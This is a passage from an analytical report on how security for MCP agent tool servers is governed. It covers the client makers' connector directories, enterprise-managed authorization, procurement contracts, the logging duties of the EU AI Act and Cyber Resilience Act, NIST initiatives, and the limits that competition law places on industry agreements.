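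Google leaves more of the security settings to each customer. According to Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store*, Gemini Enterprise blocks custom MCP servers until an administrator overrides the policy. Even then, all of the server's tools are off by default, and every call needs the user's confirmation unless the tool is labeled read-only. These are good defaults, but the administrator can choose "No authentication". PKCE, which protects login codes, is an optional checkbox, although MCP requires it of clients that use authorization.

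The directories do least for audit logs, and some of their rules hinder logging. Anthropic forbids servers to collect extra conversation data, "even for logging purposes". OpenAI tells developers to leave timestamps, trace IDs and logging metadata out of a tool's replies unless the user's request strictly needs them. Both rules protect privacy, and neither stops a server from keeping its own record of a deletion. But a signed receipt for the deletion would contain the kind of data that OpenAI wants left out.

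OpenAI's definition of read-only is also awkward because it excludes tools that can "write logs", according to its review page. Under a literal reading, a search tool would lose its read-only label if it kept an audit log of searches, though OpenAI probably means tools whose purpose is to write something.

Developers can also avoid the directories. Claude accepts custom connectors, and OpenAI offers a custom connection for private servers. Claude's directory had just over 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, notes that a Censys scan in late April found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. The two figures count different things, but most servers clearly never went through Anthropic's review. By contrast, the browsers that required encryption for HTTP/2 applied their rule to every site.

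### Control through the company's login

A company that uses an AI assistant can set some rules itself through Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026. EMA relies on the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work software.

Under MCP's usual procedure, each employee logs in to each server and approves its permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an alternative in which the employee logs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant then asks the provider for a signed statement that this person may use a file server, for example. The provider checks the employee's role, groups and any other conditions the administrator has set, and can refuse. If it agrees, the assistant exchanges the statement for an access token at the file server's login server,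 and the employee never sees a consent screen.

An administrator can therefore make authorization compulsory for the whole company without waiting for MCP to require it. When an employee leaves, removing one account also stops the assistant from getting new tokens. The company gets a single record of access decisions as well. That record would show that the employee was allowed to use the shared drive, but not that the assistant deleted three files, because the identity provider isn't involved in individual tool calls.

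Without the consent screen, employees lose the chance to notice that a reading assistant is asking for permission to write. But someone who has to approve a dozen servers on their first day is unlikely to read each screen carefully. An administrator who grants "files:write" to everyone does more harm than one careless employee, so the scopes in the company's policy now matter more.

EMA works only where the client, the server and the identity provider all support it. Okta was the first provider, and the early clients were Anthropic's products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Seven server makers, including Atlassian and Figma, supported it at launch. Adoption has been easier than for audit logs because employees have fewer logins, and server makers gain customers whose security departments might otherwise have rejected their servers.

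One aim of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-990* is to let companies control which servers their employees can use. To achieve this, a company still has to stop employees from connecting to other servers on their own. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) also depends on an unfinished IETF draft, and the OpenID Foundation has proposed an event to test whether different companies' versions work together.

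### The return of company control

The AAIF exists partly so that no single company can decide who uses MCP. Companies that make clients regain some of that power through their directories, because each can change its rules without the maintainers' approval.

Some of those rules have little to do with safety. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions that its products don't already have, which also protects its own features from competition. It lets plugins sell physical goods but not digital ones. It can remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", although the developer may appeal. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude tools that transfer money. That is a sensible precaution, but a bank can't list its payments server in either directory unless the company that runs it makes an exception.

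The rules can also change quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic promised one review process for everyone and no preferred-connector designation. By November it had the Community and Verified labels, with a fuller review for servers it considered highly useful. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since nobody can test thousands of servers by hand. But a similar change to MCP's own rules would have gone through a public proposal.

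Still, a company has less control through its directory than it would have over its own protocol. If OpenAI removes a server from its directory, the server's developer can still offer it to Claude's users without rewriting it. The directories also set requirements that MCP's maintainers have been unwilling or unable to impose, and they may be the only check for users with no security department. The arrangement would be more worrying if one assistant had most of the users, because developers would then have to follow its rules even if they disagreed with them.

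EMA gives power mainly to the customer, but the customer depends on its identity provider. Okta was the only provider that supported EMA at launch, and it employs Aaron Parecki, an editor of OAuth 2.1 who welcomed the extension. A second provider would improve this arrangement. The Agentic AI Foundation has published a post on building EMA with Keycloak, an open-source alternative.

### Buyers

The bank could refuse to buy a file server that keeps no audit log, but this works only if the bank knows what to ask for and the seller wants its business. Brazil's open-banking rules made clear what to ask for by naming FAPI and its tests. The better-known purchasing rules that affect AI agents are more general and don't name an agent protocol.

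European banks already have some of the contract rights they need. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the bank the right to inspect and audit its technology supplier. A bank could use that right to examine an MCP server's logs. The law doesn't specify what a log entry for a deleted file should contain, so the bank would have to write that into the contract.

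The US government has used its purchasing power to demand software provenance information. A 2022 White House memo required federal agencies to collect signed statements that software producers followed secure development practices, including keeping provenance information for their own code and for third-party components. The White House withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what to ask for. A procurement rule can take effect much faster than a new version of a protocol, but the buyer can also withdraw it just as quickly.

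Most private contracts are confidential, so we can't tell how often companies demand scopes, signed tools or logs. Large buyers probably get some of what they ask for. A small company that accepts a supplier's standard terms gets whatever the supplier already offers. It benefits from the demands of a large buyer, such as a bank, only if the supplier builds the requested feature into the product for everyone.

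### The AI Act's logs and marks

The EU had planned to apply most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The table includes the duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of hardware and software.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
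| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Report actively exploited flaws in products (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |
| Keep logs for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as judging creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

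An assistant that tidies a shared drive probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that the same bank used to judge whether people could repay a loan generally would be. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". On its own, this rule makes logs mandatory to implement. The companion rule, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

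The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, and who verified the results. The Act has no such list for a lending agent. It also doesn't require signatures or a tree of cryptographic fingerprints, so an administrator could change an entry without leaving a trace.

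*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and high-risk AI work together, even detailed records of tool calls, inputs and outputs are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible or from people not exercising the oversight they were given. This reading of the Act's purpose is plausible, but Article 12 is worded loosely enough for a company to argue that such records are sufficient. Until regulators or courts decide, companies will probably log whatever their software already records.

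Outside servers can also leave gaps in the record, because providers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the lending agent requests a credit history from another company's MCP server, the bank's software can record the request and the response, but not which files the server read.

Article 25(4) of the Act could help with this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or services for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The bank could therefore tell a supplier that the law requires their agreement to cover any logs the bank needs. Suppliers who offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt. This protects hobbyist developers, but it also excludes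 much of the software that agents use.

The duties do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. So a company could release a lending agent in November 2027 and never have to add the logs, as long as it made no major design changes. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

Companies whose AI generates text, pictures or sound must already mark it in a form that machines can detect. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the short delay of this duty for older systems did not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for deepfakes. A mark shows only that AI produced the content, so it does little to establish the provenance of tools.

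### Open-source stewards and manufacturers

The Cyber Resilience Act defines an open-source software steward as an organization that provides sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. The AAIF or the Linux Foundation would probably qualify because of MCP's SDKs, since the law covers software and a specification on its own is only a document.

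A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities when they ask, and report actively exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Regulators can't fine it. None of these duties would require the AAIF to make authorization, signed tools or audit logs compulsory in MCP. A policy that explains how to report a flaw in an SDK could satisfy the law without any change to the specification.

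Manufacturers have much heavier duties. Where their own risk assessment makes it relevant, their products must have a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorized access. The products must also record relevant internal activity, including data access and changes, unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must list their software's main components in a machine-readable format. Together, these requirements come close to the three safety features, though a component list is weaker than provenance because it doesn't prove who made the components.

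A company that sells a desktop assistant with an MCP client will therefore have to think about access control and logs, even though MCP leaves them optional. It will also have to take reasonable care in choosing components, including free ones. Manufacturers that find a reference SDK makes this hard will have a reason to ask MCP's maintainers for safer defaults, or to send engineers to build them.

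The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover a remote file server that a company rents out as a web service, because it covers remote processing only when the processing is part of a product and the manufacturer is responsible for it. The Act also exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. These are large gaps for MCP, where the risky tool often runs on somebody else's machine.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

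The AI Act leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asks one of three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard, and if it accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows such a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the legal duties the standard covers. A company that complies in another way has to show that its own method works, so most companies have a strong reason to use the standard.

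The AAIF can't create a harmonised standard by itself, but it could offer a logging profile to one of the three bodies, or to an international organization whose work they often adopt. The Linux Foundation has taken open specifications partway through this process before. In 2021 ISO and IEC published SPDX, a format for listing software components, as an international standard. A logging profile for MCP could specify what an entry for a tool call must contain without changing the core specification. Standardising it would take years, though, and the protocol now gets a new version every six months.

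In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. That month, its cybersecurity center published a paper proposing a project on how to identify agents, limit what they can do, and trace their actions back to a person. The paper listed MCP and OAuth among the standards the project might use.

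NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must follow much of it, and they pass the requirements on to their suppliers. Its main catalog of security controls already requires audit records to show what happened, when, where, with what result and who was involved. Those details make up most of the sample entry for the three deleted files. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalog to systems with one agent or several. If agencies adopt the adapted version, a company selling them an MCP server might need logs to win the contract, even if MCP's maintainers don't require them.

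### The limit that competition law sets

More directly, the AAIF could require its members to sell only products with authorization and audit logs. That would be risky under competition law because many members are rivals, and an agreement among them about which products to sell can keep out cheaper competitors as easily as unsafe ones.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no competition problem if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, everybody can get access on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A MUST in the MCP specification fits this description, since a company that ignores it can still sell its product and only loses the right to call it conforming. A certification mark would generally fit too, if companies could still sell without it.

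An obligation on members would lose this protection, but it wouldn't automatically be illegal. The Commission would look at its effects, such as whether the members have most of the market and whether customers could still buy something else. Even a restrictive agreement can be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share of them. In 2000 the Commission allowed washing machine makers with more than 90% of European sales to agree to stop making or importing the least efficient models. The agreement reduced choice, but the Commission accepted that lower energy bills and less pollution made up for it.

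The AAIF could make a similar case for requiring authorization on servers that can delete private data. It would be harder to justify requiring it on every server, including those that only provide public weather data. The Commission is much more suspicious when members pressure outsiders not to sell products that don't follow the standard.

Procedure matters in the United States as well. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, a rival product. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments copied the standard into law. If the largest AI companies sent staff to an MCP working group to outvote small developers on a rule that only they could afford to follow, they might face a similar antitrust claim.

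Each client maker can still set its own conditions. If Anthropic decides on its own that Claude will reject unsigned tools, European law would restrict that decision mainly if Anthropic were dominant and abused its position. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed at an AAIF meeting to reject all unsigned tools from the same day, that would be an agreement between competitors. The AAIF can safely publish the signing standard and the test, but its members should decide separately whether to refuse tools that fail.
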